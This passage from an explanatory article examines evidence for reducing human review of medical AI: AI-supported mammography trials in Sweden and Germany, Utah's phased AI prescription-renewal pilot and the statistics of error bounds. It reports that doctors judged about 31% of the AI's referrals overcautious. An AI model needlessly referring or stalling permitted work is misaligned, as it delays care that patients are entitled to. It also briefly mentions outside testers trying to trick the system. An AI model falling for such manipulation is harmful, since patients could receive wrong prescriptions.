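| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI support was unacceptably worse, and found that it was not. The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. Of these, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the group without AI, and 38 were larger or more advanced, compared with 48.

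Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have grown and become harder to treat, but others might never have troubled the woman, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis and treating them did only harm. Overdiagnosed cancers also raise sensitivity, so the AI group's higher sensitivity does not show how many of the extra cancers were worth finding.

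*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the extra cancers are evidence of a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Invasive tumours are more worrying than those confined to the milk ducts, but a small tumour that has not spread can be very slow-growing. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the panel's view is plausible but unproven.

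The trial's main result on the value of a human check is that a mammography service could drop the second reader for about nine in ten women without finding fewer cancers. But the radiologists also saw the AI's marks, so the trial can't show what would have happened if the service had dropped the second reader without giving the first one any help. It also didn't test the AI alone, because at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram.

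A second reader adds so little in the lower grades because few of the cancers are there. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a later comparison, found that 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening were in grade 10 with the version of Transpara used in MASAI. If six of 1,000 women have such cancers, about five of the six would be among the 100 women in grade 10, or one woman in 19. The other 900 women would have less than one cancer between them on average, or about one in 1,160, and the first reader would probably find most of those.

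With a newer version of the software, 93.5% of the cancers were in grade 10. That leaves about one cancer per 2,300 women in the lower grades, so the upgrade halves the number a second reader could find there. It did not improve the grading of interval cancers, about 55% of which were in grades 1 to 9 with either version. Software that better sorts the cancers radiologists already find does not necessarily help with those they miss.

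### Germany kept both readers

A larger German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025), tested AI in everyday screening of 463,094 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and they could choose whether to use the AI. The software marked examinations that looked clearly normal and alerted radiologists when they dismissed one it rated as highly suspicious.

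Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. With the AI, they recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3), and a larger share of the recalled women had cancer (17.9% compared with 14.9%). Because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, the two groups of women may have differed. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded but could not adjust for others. The 2025 results also did not include interval cancers.

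The two studies found similar increases, of 1.4 and 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women, in programmes with quite different recall rates. This similarity makes it more likely that AI support helps radiologists find cancers beyond the one Swedish trial. Only MASAI provides evidence about removing a human check, because the German programme kept both readers. The Swedish result is therefore more useful to a service short of radiologists, while one legally required to keep two readers could follow the German model.

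### Removing review in stages

A pilot program in Utah goes further than either study by aiming to end routine human review. The company Doctronic uses an AI to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. A patient proves her identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. The AI either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

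The terms are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Review shrinks in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal after the AI has issued it.
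3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The signed agreement limits the first phase to 250 patients in total. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) instead describes it as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much stricter test because the approved list spans at least nine classes.

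The second phase shortens the wait for patients but doesn't save doctors any time. It can still prevent harm, because a doctor who spots a mistake the next day can stop a 90-day supply before the patient has taken much of it. That works less well for a drug that can cause harm within hours.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but unlike the FDA's change control plans, it sets no pass mark in advance. The state also agreed not to discipline doctors for being the named prescriber on prescriptions the AI renews, but patients can still sue the company.

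In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for an immediate suspension. Officials refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good answer for the first phase, but it does not address the board's concern about what comes later.

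According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic rated the risk from its AI's disagreements with doctors as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. There was no solid evidence of benefit yet.

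The state then published results from the first five months, summarised in ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

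For every 1,000 requests, that means about 65 renewals on which a doctor would have wanted to know more, and about 87 unnecessary referrals. Doctors would still handle 280 cases without routine review. If a review costs $10 and the doctors were right in every disagreement, reviewing the AI's approvals is worth the cost if the disagreements would otherwise have caused an average of more than about $110 of harm each. The harm from a missing blood test depends on the drug, and may be far below or far above that amount.

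These agreement rates are weak evidence of safety. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed a small sample, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, although the state has begun an independent review. The doctors also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might agree with a renewal she would have refused after talking to the patient. The American College of Physicians (ACP) told the board in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently.

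A different kind of evidence supported letting an eye-screening AI work without review. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes, with no specialist checking the AI's results at the clinic. The AI correctly identified 87.2% of those with the eye disease it screened for and 90.7% of those without it, meeting targets set in advance with the FDA. Comparing a system's results with patients' actual condition is more convincing than asking whether a doctor agrees with them, but it is harder to do for prescriptions because the right decision may be debatable.

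Utah has approved more pilots. In autumn 2026, it allowed Nolla Health's AI to issue first prescriptions for acne creams to adults, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from pre-approved treatments and does not handle severe acne or prescribe pills. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. Other pilots involve the companies Legion and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

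The legal basis remains uncertain. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law, the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology. For now, the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### What 250 cases without an error can prove

Suppose doctors review 250 of an AI's decisions and find no serious error. The true rate could still be above zero. If each decision has a chance p of being seriously wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one for which this chance is 5%:

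(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 250 cases, it gives 3/250 = 1.2%. An AI with that error rate would make about 120 serious mistakes in 10,000 renewals, but it would have about a 5% chance of making none in a test of 250 cases.

The table applies the rule to the two Utah pilots, counting one decision per patient and assuming that doctors find no serious errors in that stage.

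| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Highest likely error rate | Nolla, acne creams | Highest likely error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | 250 patients | 1.2% | 100 patients | 3% |
| Review after issue | 1,000 patients | 0.3% | 500 patients, checked daily | 0.6% |
| Sampling | 5–10% each month | Depends on volume | Weekly sample | Depends on volume |

The real limits are probably higher. If reviewers catch only half of the serious errors, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a serious error rate of 2.4%. The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test. Doctronic's list has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients would average fewer than two per drug, and most would probably be taking the common ones.

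Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on the break-even rate. In the first example, where each error does $10,000 of harm and the break-even rate is 2.9%, about 100 reliably checked cases with no errors would be enough to justify ending review. But suppose a serious error with a blood thinner does $50,000 of harm, a review costs $10, and reviewers catch half of the errors and do no damage themselves. Review is then worth its cost unless the error rate is below 0.04%. Showing that the rate is that low would take 7,500 cases in which checkers found no errors, or 15,000 if the checkers miss half of them.

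Doctronic's list includes both the blood thinner apixaban and vitamin D. If a mistake with vitamin D does only $100 of harm, the same $10 review is worth its cost only when the AI is wrong more than 20% of the time. The state could therefore end review of vitamin renewals early and keep having a doctor check every blood thinner renewal, instead of moving all 190 drugs to the next phase together.
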